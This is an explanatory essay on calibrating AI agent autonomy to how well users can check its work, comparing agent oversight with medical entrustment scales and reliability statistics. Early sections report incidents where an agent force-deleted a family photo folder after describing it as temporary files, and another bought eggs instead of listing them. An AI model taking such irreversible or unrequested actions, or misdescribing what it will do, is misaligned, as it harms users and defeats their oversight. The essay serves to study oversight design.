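# Matching an AI agent's autonomy to its user's ability to check its work

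## What does it mean to match an agent's autonomy to its user's competence?

AI agents are software systems, built around one or more AI models, that act towards a goal someone has given them. They edit files, send messages, fill in forms and make payments. A developer can let an agent complete a task on its own or make it stop at certain points for a person's approval. Approval protects against the agent's mistakes only if the person giving it can tell good work from bad, and people differ widely in this ability, even on the same task with the same agent. A competence-sensitive policy is a rule for how much the agent may do alone that takes the user's ability into account.

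In February 2026 Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works directly on a computer's files, to organise his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked to delete files it had identified as temporary Microsoft Office files, and Davidov agreed. A folder holding about fifteen years of family photographs then disappeared. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes a screenshot of the agent's message, which attributed the loss to a script that had force-deleted a folder it wrongly treated as empty. Because the command ran in the terminal, a text window for typing commands, the files bypassed the Trash. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that backups and standard recovery tools also failed, until Apple's support staff pointed Davidov to an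 iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for thirty days. The story is Davidov's own account, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* presents it as an allegation.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sort 695 documented incidents into twelve kinds of failure. They place the Davidov case under "limited visibility", where users cannot tell what an agent is doing, has done or will do next. The case is awkward for anyone who trusts approval steps, because Davidov used one. He approved a description of some files but did not see the command that did the damage. Landymore calls him a developer, and many programmers would have recognised that command as dangerous, so he might well have stopped it if the screen had shown it.

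Showing users more of an agent's work is not always enough for them to check it, though. In another incident from the same collection, the agent in Lovable, a website-building tool, wrote a login guard with inverted logic, which let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw. A user who cannot read code could have examined that function at length and still approved it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that traces of an agent's actions do not by themselves produce effective oversight. In the experiments of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who could see an agent's steps still missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on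 their accuracy.

### Agent, principal and autonomy

The word "agent" has no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's version ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf") with Anthropic's, which depends on whether a language model directs its own process and tool use. The important part for oversight is that an agent acts. A chatbot's wrong answer usually does no harm until somebody relies on it, but an agent's wrong action may already have changed a file or spent money by the time anyone looks.

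The principal is the person the agent acts for, who is usually but not always the user. The person who bears the loss may also be someone other than the user. Davidov, for example, gave the instructions, but the photographs were his wife's.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper distinguishes autonomy from the range of actions open to the agent and from the agent's capability, two properties that people often confuse with it. A program that can only call a calculator, but runs unattended in the background all day, has high autonomy and a very narrow range of actions. A strong agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy, while a mediocre one may run unattended on a simple, well-defined job.

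A developer therefore chooses how much autonomy an agent has, and that choice can change the consequences of a mistake. Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen for about $31. They point out that if the developers had configured the agent only to report, the same request would have produced a list. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) likewise rates capability and permitted autonomy on separate scales, though it then sets a maximum level of autonomy for each level of capability.

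### The five roles a user can have

Feng and colleagues name their autonomy levels after what is left for the user to do. To show that the levels do not depend on the agent's abilities, they use the same agent and the same request at every level. The agent is one model with a web browser, a code runner and a document editor, and the request is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

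At the lowest level of autonomy, the user is an **operator** who plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request or completes a line of code. A **collaborator** shares the planning and the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, the user rewrites it, and the user may keep the data analysis and leave the reading to the agent. The user can also take over any of the agent's work at any time. When the user is a **consultant**, the agent takes the initiative for long stretches and comes back for direction, for instance on which literature to examine more closely. The user can comment, pause the work and request changes, but may be unable to edit the output or take control directly.

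The agent contacts an **approver** only when it meets an obstacle it cannot clear alone, such as a login page, or when an action is consequential enough to need approval. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent asks a consultant what they want from the final report, but with an approver it picks a format itself and asks for a yes or no. The **observer**, at the top of the scale, can only read a log of what the agent does and press an emergency off-switch.

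The scale has caught on as a way to describe products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses it in documenting 30 widely deployed agents, and includes only systems that reach at least the collaborator level.

The five roles specify the user's powers. Feng and colleagues touch on whether the user can exercise those powers well, but they don't build this into the scale. They write that an agent whose user is a consultant needs some knowledge of what expertise and preferences that user can contribute. They ask how to keep approvers from rubber-stamping. They also allow that when material is too complex for the user to follow, involving the user may introduce errors the agent would have avoided. Yet they propose a certificate that depends only on the agent's technical specification and operating environment. In it, a third party would state the highest level at which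 the agent may run, and that level would be the same whether the user was a novice or an expert. The certificate only sets a maximum, though, and nothing in the proposal prevents a developer from going lower for some users.

### Two rates that measure checking

Checking ability is how well a person can judge an agent's output on a given task. It takes two numbers to describe:

- **Catch rate**: the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer detects and stops.
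- **Wrongful rejection rate**: the share of the agent's correct actions that the reviewer blocks.

Catch rate alone is a poor measure of a reviewer's skill, because someone who rejects everything stops every error but also blocks all the useful work. Someone who rejects half of the agent's actions at random has a catch rate of 50% and a wrongful rejection rate of 50%. Skill therefore shows in the gap between the two rates, whereas a reviewer who only becomes stricter tends to raise both. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) make the same distinction using signal detection theory, a theory of telling signal from noise, which separates a person's sensitivity to errors from their tendency to report one on given evidence.

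Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well 86 Python programmers judged assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line stating what must be true at some point in a program. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones. If calling an assertion incorrect counts as blocking it, their catch rate was about 49% and their wrongful rejection rate about 26%. Random guessing would have caught about as many incorrect assertions but rejected half of the correct ones, so the programmers had some skill and leaned towards accepting assertions. The usual index of sensitivity, d′, converts each rate into a position on the normal curve and takes the difference. Here it is roughly 0.6, where zero means guessing.

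The practical result also depends on how often the agent errs. If 10 of every 100 assertions are wrong, reviewers with these rates would stop about five of them, let the other five through, and send back about 23 of the 90 correct ones.

Both rates depend on the task and the surroundings as well as the person. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent, and some of the agent's code contained planted defects that the supplied checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed the planted defect 75% of the time on one task and 8% on another. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise when to step in and the control to do it. On the night of the photographs, if that is when it happened, the catch rate would have been zero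 for any user, because the interface gave nobody a chance to stop the command.

### What checking ability is not

Being able to check a job is related to being able to do it, but a person can have either ability without much of the other. One task set by Dissanayake and colleagues was to turn a member's charges into a running total, and the planted defect ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund, and expecting zero, would have exposed it. That test requires knowing what a refund is, but very little Python. Conversely, the seven participants who rated themselves advanced programmers could presumably have written such functions unaided, yet they fixed only 57.1% of the planted defects. The 23 intermediate programmers fixed 39.1% and the six beginners 16.7%. The advanced and beginner groups are small, so the increase with experience is more trustworthy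 than the exact figures.

In the same experiment, people's experience with agentic tools had no detectable association with whether they fixed the defects. Someone who delegates to agents every day may have become quicker at writing instructions without getting better at spotting bad results. Participants were also usually confident when they missed a defect, rating their confidence four or five out of five on 79% of those tasks.

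A user is normally the authority on the goal but may still be unable to judge the method. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues, "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation", and accepted the code after running the test cases. Davidov also knew what he wanted, which was to keep the photographs. An agent has good reason to defer to its user on goals, but if it takes the user's approval as evidence that a method is sound, it may be relying on a judgement the user never made.

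### One agent, three users

A small firm might use an agent to keep its accounts. The agent matches bank transactions to invoices and receipts, categorises each transaction, reconciles the books with the bank balance, then prepares and files the tax return. Its user might be the firm's owner, who has no accounting training; a bookkeeper, who works with ledgers daily but does not specialise in tax; or a chartered accountant. The agent, the records and the approval screen are the same in all three cases.

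Suppose the agent books an entire loan repayment as an expense, when only the interest should be. The owner remembers making the payment and approves the entry. The bookkeeper would probably notice the error. But the owner and the bookkeeper might both miss a deduction that tax law disallows in the firm's circumstances, and it could then reach the tax office unless the accountant checks the work.

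The owner can also be better than the accountant at catching a mistake. If the agent books a laptop as office equipment when the owner bought it for a daughter, the owner knows at once, while the accountant sees an ordinary receipt. The owner has better information about the facts and purposes behind the books. Calling the owner "incompetent" would miss this, and so would a single catch rate averaged over every kind of mistake.

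The five roles ask different things of these people:

| User's role | What the user does with the accounts | What the user must be able to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Makes the entries and completes the return, with suggestions from the agent | Nearly every step, since the user does the work |
| Collaborator | Divides the work, perhaps keeping the return and handing over the bank matching | Which parts to keep, and whether the agent's parts are right |
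| Consultant | Answers the agent's questions, such as whether a purchase was private | The matters the agent raises |
| Approver | Signs off the return before filing | Whether the finished return is right |
| Observer | Reads the log and can switch the agent off | Whether something has gone badly enough to stop the agent |

The owner could be a useful consultant on private purchases but a poor approver of the return. Moving the owner down to operator would not help, because an operator needs more accounting knowledge than any other role in the table. The firm could instead have an outside reviewer, a competent person other than the user, check the return before it goes out.

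The most developed comparison for such decisions comes from medicine, where teaching hospitals set levels for how closely a senior doctor supervises a trainee. Hospitals presume that the supervisor is competent, while the trainee's ability varies, so closer supervision is a sensible response to a weak trainee. In the accounts example, the agent stays the same and the supervisor varies. Closer supervision by the accountant may catch many mistakes, but closer supervision by the owner may mean more screens to approve and, as Gaube and colleagues warn of human oversight generally, some new errors. This contrast is simplified, because senior doctors also differ in skill, and an agent's reliability changes from task to task and with each new version of its model.

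## How does medicine decide how much independence a trainee gets?

Doctors qualify several years before hospitals let them work alone. In that time, a senior colleague first watches them, then stays within reach, then stops checking. Somebody has to decide when each change is safe. Medical educators call this decision entrustment, and it lets a trainee do a clinical task at a stated level of supervision.

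The idea grew out of problems with an older way of assessing trainees, in which supervisors rated them on a programme's list of broad competencies, such as professionalism, communication and medical knowledge. Olle ten Cate, the Dutch education researcher behind much of the newer approach, writes in *Entrustment as Assessment* (2016) that supervisors find these ratings hard to make and often can't use them to judge whether someone can work unsupervised. A surgeon deciding whether to leave a trainee alone in the operating theatre, for example, gets little help from the trainee's good mark for communication. *Entrustability Scales* (2016) argues for scales that match the everyday judgements supervisors should already be making, such as whether this resident could complete this task independently.

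Programmes also find it hard to hold people back. At workshops and conferences in 2022 and 2023, ten Cate asked 329 clinical educators whether they had ever signed off a trainee without full confidence that the trainee had met critical objectives. *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education* (Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues, 2024) reports that many remembered doing so. An informal poll of conference audiences can't show how common this is, but supervisors evidently do sometimes certify trainees they have doubts about.

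### What an EPA specifies

Entrustment applies to a defined piece of work, which educators call an entrustable professional activity (EPA). Ten Cate and Taylor (2021), in *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity*, define it as a unit of professional practice that a programme can fully hand over to a trainee who has shown the competence to do it unsupervised. "Managing patients with cataract", a clouding of the eye's lens, is an EPA, but a steady hand is not, because it is a quality of the trainee rather than a piece of work.

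The work must also be a real contribution to care that, in ten Cate and Taylor's words, "does not have to be checked again". A student nurse who takes a temperature and records it, with no second check, is doing a tiny EPA. A medical student may rank the possible diagnoses for a patient, but if a supervisor always reviews the list before anyone acts on it, ten Cate and Taylor consider the task perhaps no more than an excellent exercise.

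A full description has eight parts. The title comes first, followed by a specification of what the task includes and its limits. Some limits apply without being written down. For example, a trainee whom a general hospital trusts with complex births may need closer supervision for a while after moving to a referral centre that takes only the most difficult cases.

The third part lists the risks of failure. For cataract surgery, these include a tear in the capsule behind the lens, infection inside the eye afterwards, a detached retina, and the patient's anxiety and costs. Ten Cate and Taylor added this part because assessors deciding about a struggling trainee tend to dwell on the consequences for the trainee and forget future patients.

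Two further parts name the competencies that matter most for the task and the knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience the trainee needs. The sixth describes what evidence is needed and how much. For most of the smaller EPAs in its clerkships, Utrecht's medical school asks for two discussions and two observations, all recent and satisfactory. "Satisfactory" means the teacher is willing to state that the student is ready to work without a supervisor in the room.

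Counting a trainee's procedures is a poor substitute for checking their results. Ten Cate and Taylor cite a study of colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. The customary threshold for independence was 140 supervised procedures, but the trainees in the study did not all reach a 90% success rate until they had done 500. Ten Cate and Taylor accept that a programme may require a minimum number before it considers entrustment, but reaching that number doesn't establish that the trainee is skilled.

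The seventh part lists the supervision level the programme expects at each stage of training, and the last gives the time after which the entrustment expires if the person stops practising. Some tasks need practice every week or month, while others can go unpractised for a few years. After the entrustment expires, the practitioner can give up the task or work under supervision until others trust them again. A medical school can set the expiry date but cannot enforce it on people who have left.

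### The five levels of supervision

Ten Cate and Taylor describe five main levels:

1. The trainee may be present and observe, but may not do the task.
2. The trainee may do the task under direct supervision, with the supervisor in the room and ready to step in.
3. The trainee may do the task under indirect supervision, with no supervisor in the room but one quickly available.
4. The trainee may work unsupervised.
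5. The trainee may supervise more junior trainees.

A trainee has a separate level for each task, so the same person can be at level 4 for routine check-ups and level 2 for surgery. The levels also mean different things on different scales. *Assessment of Pediatric Residents in the United States* uses a scale where level 4 still involves indirect supervision, with discussion of selected complex cases, and only level 5 means working without supervision.

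Other versions divide the middle of the scale more finely. For Taiwan's radiation technologists, *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)* splits indirect supervision into three levels, in which the supervisor checks every item, checks the key items, or checks key items only if needed. The supervisor inspects finished work without having watched it being done, much like someone approving an AI agent's output.

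### Looking back and looking ahead

Educators have built one kind of scale for supervisors to record how much help a trainee needed today, and another to judge how much supervision the trainee should have next time.

Retrospective scales rate how much help the supervisor gave the trainee in a past case. On the five-point Ottawa scale, developed for surgery, the supervisor chooses a point from "I had to do" to "I did not need to be there". The Zwisch scale, also from surgery, runs from "show and tell" through active and passive help to "supervision only". According to *“Languaging” tacit judgment in formal postgraduate assessment*, such scales record observable facts about what the supervisor did in one case and leave out what the supervisor felt.

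The Chen scale is prospective. In the version used in *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance* (Basehore, Wang and colleagues, 2020), supervisors rated how far they would trust a medical student "during their next patient encounter". From least to most trust, the answers were not at all; only with a supervisor in the room; with indirect supervision and every finding double-checked; with indirect supervision and only key findings double-checked; and without supervision.

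The researchers collected 4,217 forms on 353 third-year students. Depending on the EPA, between 68% and 74% of the decisions fell on the two levels with double-checking. Across all clerkships, students' average entrustment levels correlated at 0.70 to 0.77 with their average ratings for the matching clinical skills, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In obstetrics and gynaecology the correlations were only 0.39 to 0.51. The same supervisors gave both ratings on the same form, so even the higher correlations mainly show that their opinions were consistent, which doesn't mean they were accurate.

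A prospective judgement must cover situations the supervisor has not seen. A trainee may complete an easy operation without help and earn the rating "I did not need to be there" without showing what they would do if it went wrong. To account for this, *Entrustment Decision Making* (2021) adds a level to Miller's pyramid, a standard scheme of medical assessment that rises from "knows" through "knows how" and "shows how" to "does". The new top level, "trusted", is for a learner whose educators accept the risks of the work and judge that the learner has enough experience to cope with the unexpected. Prospective and retrospective judgements are easy to confuse in practice, and some clinical teachers fill in a prospective scale as a report of what they have just watched.

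### Decisions on the spot and decisions by committee

Supervisors make most entrustment decisions informally, in the course of their work. On a busy evening, for example, a supervisor may tell a trainee to assess and admit a patient and, if the patient is stable, to discuss the case in the morning. Ten Cate and Taylor call this an ad hoc decision, meaning that it applies to one patient on one occasion and sets no precedent.

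A formal, or summative, decision allows a trainee to see a given kind of patient alone from then on. It works like a licence for one task, so it is meant to rest on several kinds of evidence from several people. A clinical competency committee usually makes this decision after reviewing the trainee's record. For *Assessment of Pediatric Residents in the United States*, researchers twice a year collected the levels that committees at 15 US paediatric programmes had assigned to trainees for 17 entrustable professional activities (EPAs).

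Ten Cate and Taylor warn committees against a "calculation of competence", in which a trainee passes automatically after collecting the required number of assessments. They have seen it harm learning and the quality of decisions. They consider more evidence appropriate when the task varies widely between patients or when the trainee will work unsupervised afterwards, but they leave the final judgement to experts.

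### One trainee and the cataract EPA

Suppose a trainee eye surgeon joins a department that uses the cataract EPA. She starts at level 1, spending the first weeks watching consultants examine patients, operate on them and see them again afterwards.

At level 2 she operates with a consultant beside her. In one operation, the consultant takes over after the capsule behind the lens tears, and marks "I had to do" on the Ottawa form. The next day's case is straightforward, and the consultant marks "I did not need to be there". Neither rating is enough to decide what she should be allowed to do next month.

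To find out, the consultant holds what ten Cate and Taylor call an entrustment-based discussion. It explores whether she knows what to do, has the background knowledge and is aware of the risks, and how she would handle an unusual patient or a complication. They suggest that even a simple question like "what will you do when you don't know what to do?" can be revealing. If she would carry on despite a torn capsule, the consultant has a good reason to stay in the room, even if her last ten operations were neat.

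She gives sensible answers, and other consultants observe her over the following months. The committee reads their reports alongside comments from nurses and patients, and moves her to level 3. A consultant now waits elsewhere in the building. One afternoon the consultant decides to stay with her because the patient has had earlier surgery on the same eye, but this does not change her formal level.

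Ten Cate and Taylor think trainees should ask for promotion when they feel ready. She later asks the committee and reaches level 4, then leaves for two years of research. Surgical programme directors report that residents' skills decline markedly after such breaks, and her entrustment has expired by the time she returns. She operates under supervision again until the department is satisfied.

### What leads a supervisor to trust

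Another consultant might have let the trainee work alone earlier or later. Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues group the influences on an entrustment decision into five categories: the trainee, the supervisor, the task, the setting, and the relationship between trainee and supervisor.

For the trainee, they list five qualities: agency, reliability, integrity, capability and humility. Capability is the one an examination would test. Humility means knowing one's limits and being willing to ask for help, and Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues consider it central to clinical entrustment. It matters at level 3 because the supervisor is out of the room and depends on the trainee to notice trouble and call. An AI agent that contacts its user only when it meets an obstacle needs the same quality, because the user has little protection if the agent fails to recognise the obstacle.

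A task calls for more caution when it is complex, when the patient is very ill or when a mistake would be hard to correct. The setting also matters, including how many patients are waiting and what help is nearby. The relationship between supervisor and trainee matters because trust usually starts from credentials or first impressions and only later rests on their experience of working together.

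Supervisors differ in how readily they trust people in general and how much risk they will tolerate, and their past experiences and emotions affect both. A committee can reduce the effect of these differences by pooling several people's views, but how well this works has to be measured.

### The supervisor's own competence

In the cataract example, everyone who judged the trainee's surgery could do the operation. The framework mostly assumes that supervisors can do the work they judge. None of the eight parts of an EPA description specifies what supervisors must know, or how well they must be able to spot a mistake, before their judgement counts.

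Supervisory skill does matter at level 5, where supervising juniors is a further step after working unsupervised. The model of Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues also includes the supervisor's experience and ability to provide support, and in it trainees form their own view of the supervisor's credibility. But Gin and colleagues note that most of the evidence on entrustment decisions concerns the trainee and the task, and ask for more studies of the supervisor.

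Cianciolo and Kegg (2013), in *Behavioral Specification of the Entrustment Process*, noted that hospitals more often assess supervisors on their personal characteristics than on what they do. Cianciolo and Kegg wanted training programmes to give high priority to assessing whether supervisors can use direct evidence of a trainee's competence when deciding how far to trust that trainee.

A weak supervisor can distort the scales. The Ottawa scale records whether the supervisor intervened. If a trainee makes an error and the supervisor doesn't notice, the supervisor may sincerely report that they weren't needed, and the trainee's score goes up. An agent's approval history has the same flaw. Fifty approvals in a row could mean that the agent made no mistakes or that its user caught none. A developer who loosened the controls based on that history would give the most freedom to agents whose users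 check least well.

Prospective scales have the same problem, since the same person still makes the judgement about next time. The framework also has no rule for adjusting the trainee's level when the supervisor lacks the skill to check the work. That omission is understandable in a hospital, where supervisors have usually had the same training and hold a licence. The user of an AI agent may have neither the training nor a licence, and many products require only an account.

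### Applying entrustment to AI tools

Medical educators have begun to apply entrustment to AI, mostly to the tools their own schools use. *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing whether a tool can be trusted with a particular educational task, such as screening medical school applications or appraising the quality of teachers' feedback. The assessment considers the tool's ability (competence to perform the task accurately), integrity (transparency and honesty) and benevolence (alignment with ethical principles). The paper also proposes an entrustment scale made for AI.

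Their proposal keeps the most useful feature of an EPA, granting trust task by task. A school might let a tool comment on practice essays but not use it in admissions. However, all three characteristics describe the tool, so it could score well on each even if the person responsible for it could not recognise a bad result.

*SCALES-AI*, a similar framework for emergency medicine education, adds equity to the three characteristics and explicitly rates AI tools, not trainees or faculty, from 0 to 5. It ties how closely a tool is supervised and how often it is audited to the tool's level, and calls for a new rating when the model, the prompt or the clinical guidelines change. The new rating is a counterpart to the expiry date on an EPA, except that a tool can change suddenly even when it is in constant use, while a person's skill fades through lack of practice.

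In *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) build on the work of Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, but ask which functions a school may delegate to AI rather than how trustworthy the tool is in general. Level 0 of their scale covers functions that AI should not have, such as unreviewed decisions about grades or admissions. AI is a clerical assistant at level 1, a learning aid at level 2 and a simulator or coach at level 3. At level 4 it helps teachers design cases and exams, and at level 5 it informs serious judgements, for example by summarising a student's record for a competency committee.

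Patil and colleagues' scale for AI functions has numbered levels like medicine's, but supervision increases at higher levels, whereas a trainee's decreases, because they order the levels by the harm that an unreviewed error would do. Level 5 requires local validation, audit trails, human accountability and a way to appeal. An agent developer who used "level" in both senses could easily relax controls where the AI scale calls for tightening them.

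Patil and colleagues also acknowledge limits to the comparison with trainees. As they describe it, an AI system doesn't learn from a supervisor's correction as a trainee does, isn't morally accountable for the outcome, and may get worse without warning after an update. They therefore separate the decision to entrust a function to the AI from the decision to entrust work to the learner using it. Their levels address the first decision, and they leave the second to existing medical frameworks.

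They worry about weak human supervision. They want faculty to be trained to evaluate AI output, and they point out that the field has no agreed instrument for certifying that learners can use AI safely. But the level they assign to a function does not depend on the supervisor's ability. They argue that most of the uses they call ready or promising carry low stakes in the nonclinical years, because errors are "easily checked against a still-developing knowledge base". That reason seems backwards, since gaps in a student's knowledge make errors hard to see. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers to clinical scenarios, and add that even experienced clinicians can be unsure how to interpret AI recommendations.

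*Beyond Automation*, a paper on responsibility in medicine, argues that meaningful oversight of medical AI takes competence and independent judgement, not just a human's formal presence. *AI In Dental Education* comes closest to turning that principle into a rule. It says that before trainees take on AI-related tasks within an entrustable professional activity (EPA), they should show that they are competent without AI and that their confidence matches their accuracy.

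This policy bases access on competence, which suits a dental school because every student is expected to become competent. Applied to the small firm's accounts, it would give the agent to the chartered accountant and withhold it from the owner, who has the most to gain from the help. It also relies partly on whether a person can do the work, which is an imperfect guide to whether they can check it.

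## How reliable are judgements of entrustment?

Committees pool several supervisors' opinions because supervisors differ in how readily they trust a trainee. Researchers have tried to estimate how many opinions a committee needs. Most of this research uses generalizability theory, a statistical method that divides the variation in ratings among its sources and predicts how much error will remain in an average of several ratings.

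### How generalizability theory works

A committee would like to know the average rating a trainee would get if every supervisor in the specialty rated them on every task and in every setting, using a five-level supervision scale. Statisticians call this average the universe score. In practice the committee has only a sample of ratings, and each can differ from the universe score for several reasons. The supervisor may be strict with everybody, or may particularly like this trainee. The task may be hard, or the setting may be a crowded emergency department. The trainee may manage ear disease well and nosebleeds badly. The effects of anything else, such as an unusual patient, a bad night's sleep or a slip on the form, are grouped together as the residual.

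A statistical model estimates how much each source contributes to the variance, which is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. Suppose differences in supervisors' strictness add a variance of 10 to a single rating. If five supervisors each give one rating, these differences add only 10 ÷ 5 = 2 to the variance of the average, because strict and lenient supervisors partly cancel out. If one supervisor gives 20 ratings, they still add 10, because the same strictness affects every rating. More raters therefore reduce the error from strictness, more tasks reduce the error from task difficulty, and more observations reduce the residual error.

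The dependability coefficient, Phi, compares what remains with the real differences between trainees:

Phi = trainee variance ÷ (trainee variance + remaining error variance)

Phi ranges from 0, when the scores reflect nothing about the trainee, to 1, when they reflect only the trainee. Some studies instead report the generalizability coefficient, or G, which ignores anything that raises or lowers all trainees' scores equally. G is suitable for ranking trainees, because a strict examiner who marks everybody down by the same amount doesn't change their order. But an entrustment committee decides whether a trainee has reached a particular level, so the examiner's strictness matters and Phi is the better guide. G is usually higher than Phi. Researchers often aim for a coefficient of 0.70, or 0.80 when more depends on the decision, but nobody has shown that either threshold makes a decision safe.

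### What 45,526 observations in Taiwan found

*Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to data from Taiwan's national assessment platform, covering all 35 accredited ear, nose and throat programmes. Between August 2022 and May 2026, 448 supervisors recorded 45,526 observations of 466 residents. The ratings covered 11 EPAs, such as managing a patient with vertigo or a threatened airway, in operating theatres, wards, emergency departments, outpatient clinics and consultations.

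The table below gives the shares of variance that Chen and colleagues found, in per cent, and how much of each would remain in two different averages of 20 observations. Both averages cover five tasks and three settings, but one uses five raters and the other uses only one.

| Source of variance | One observation | 20 observations, five raters | 20 observations, one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 26.9 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
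| Rater | 10.8 | 2.2 | 10.8 |
| Task | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Setting | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Resident-by-rater | 10.4 | 2.1 | 10.4 |
| Resident-by-task | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Rater-by-task | 3.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Residual | 40.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **Phi** | **0.27** | **0.76** | **0.51** |

For a single observation, Phi is the resident's share of the variation, about 0.27. The other 73.1 points out of 100 are error. Spreading 20 observations over five raters cuts that error to about 8.5 points, so Phi rises to 26.9 ÷ (26.9 + 8.5) = 0.76. When one rater makes all 20, about 26 points of error remain and Phi is only 0.51. Chen and colleagues don't report the single-rater case, but it follows from their variances.

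More observations by that one rater would hardly help. Even with unlimited observations across unlimited tasks and settings, the scores would still reflect the rater's general strictness and their particular view of the resident, so phi could not exceed 26.9 ÷ (26.9 + 10.8 + 10.4), or 0.56. An AI agent's approval history has a similar limit if it all comes from one user, although the Taiwanese figures don't apply to it.

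Adding raters can reduce the total number of observations needed for a reliable judgement. In a projection with six tasks and four settings, six raters needed 30 observations between them to reach a reliability coefficient (Phi) of 0.80, whereas eight raters needed 20.

Even with a Phi of 0.80, an individual's score is quite uncertain. With 30 observations over six raters, six tasks and four settings, the standard error is 0.28 of a supervision level, so the 95% range is a little over half a level either way. A committee could confidently tell a resident at level 2 from one at level 4, but not one at level 3 from one at 3.5. With a single observation, the standard error is about 0.9 of a level.

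Most Taiwanese residents had far more than 30 observations. The median was 87, by nine raters, which would give a Phi of 0.87 if the observations were evenly spread. They were somewhat uneven, with one rater typically supplying 27% of a resident's observations and one setting supplying 51%. By the same calculation, this would lower Phi only to about 0.85 if the rest were even. Although 88.4% of residents had at least 30 observations, only 70.8% also had the six raters, six tasks and four settings that the projection assumed. Chen and colleagues suggest that the platform could flag residents who have enough observations but too little variety.

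The residual is the largest share in the table and is only partly explained. It doesn't directly measure disagreement between raters, because no two of them scored the same encounter. Supervisors gave ratings 0.34 of a level lower in advanced cases than in routine ones, but accounting for this reduced the residual only from 40.1% to 39.1%. Some of the residual may reflect learning, because residents presumably improved during nearly four years of data collection and the model has no term for time.

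### Why the number needed runs from three to over 560

In *How well do workplace-based assessments support summative entrustment decisions?*, Ryan, Gielissen and colleagues (2024) got far less encouraging results from 53,565 assessments of medical students at seven institutions. They ran 77 analyses, grouping the data by features such as the task and the rating scale. The number of assessments needed for a Phi of 0.70 ranged from three to more than 560, with a median of 60. In 59 of the analyses, differences between students accounted for less than 10% of the variance.

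The number of ratings needed depends largely on s, the trainee's share of the variance in one rating. If every rating comes from a new rater, on a new task and in a new setting, reaching a Phi of 0.70 takes about 2.33 × (1 − s) ÷ s ratings. That is seven ratings at Taiwan's 27%, 21 at 10%, 56 at 4%, and about 580 at 0.4%.

The trainee's share depends on how much the trainees differ, as well as on how well supervisors rate them. Taiwan's residents ranged from the third to the seventh year after medical school. The specialty society expects level 2 on every task in the third year and level 5 on all but one in the seventh, so seniority alone would spread the ratings out. If seniority accounted for half of the resident variance, 20 observations by five raters would give a Phi of about 0.61 among residents in the same year, instead of 0.76. Ryan and colleagues studied students on clerkships, the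 hospital placements of medical school, who are probably much closer to one another in ability. Their low figures may therefore partly reflect the similarity of the students, as well as inconsistency among the raters.

Studies of students can also find that few assessments are needed. In *Implementation of Core Entrustable Professional Activities in the Internal Medicine Clerkship*, a study at the University of Minnesota, Lister, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) found that five assessments by five raters were enough for a coefficient of 0.80. But their coefficient was G, which can be much higher than Phi. Ten well-spread observations in Taiwan, for example, gave a G of 0.77 and a Phi of 0.65. They also calculated G from only 72 of their 398 students, on one task, taking a history and examining the patient. At five assessments per task, covering all 13 of the school's tasks would take 65 assessments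 per student, but students averaged 25 during the eight-week clerkship.

Lister and colleagues credit their low number partly to a simplified scale and to faculty coaches with special training in assessment. *Implementing Core Entrustable Professional Activities in Emergency Medicine Clerkships* (Griebie, Dale and colleagues, 2026) studied the emergency placement at the same school, which had the same scale and specially trained coaches. Six raters on six occasions produced a G of only 0.70, calculated from 68 students on a different task, recognising patients who need urgent care. Trained coaches and a simplified scale may help, but they evidently don't always bring the number down to five.

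In *There is no "too small" for frequent workplace-based assessment*, Tessmann, Marty and colleagues (2024) calculated that anaesthesia trainees in Switzerland needed at least 12 assessments to reach a Phi of 0.70, with three tasks each rated by four supervisors. Their phone app had collected 3,936 assessments of 295 trainees, but the calculation used only 20 trainees with suitably complete records. The median trainee had eight assessments by three supervisors after five months. Nearly half of all assessments came from supervisor-trainee pairs with at least four assessments, and repeated ratings by the same supervisor add least to Phi.

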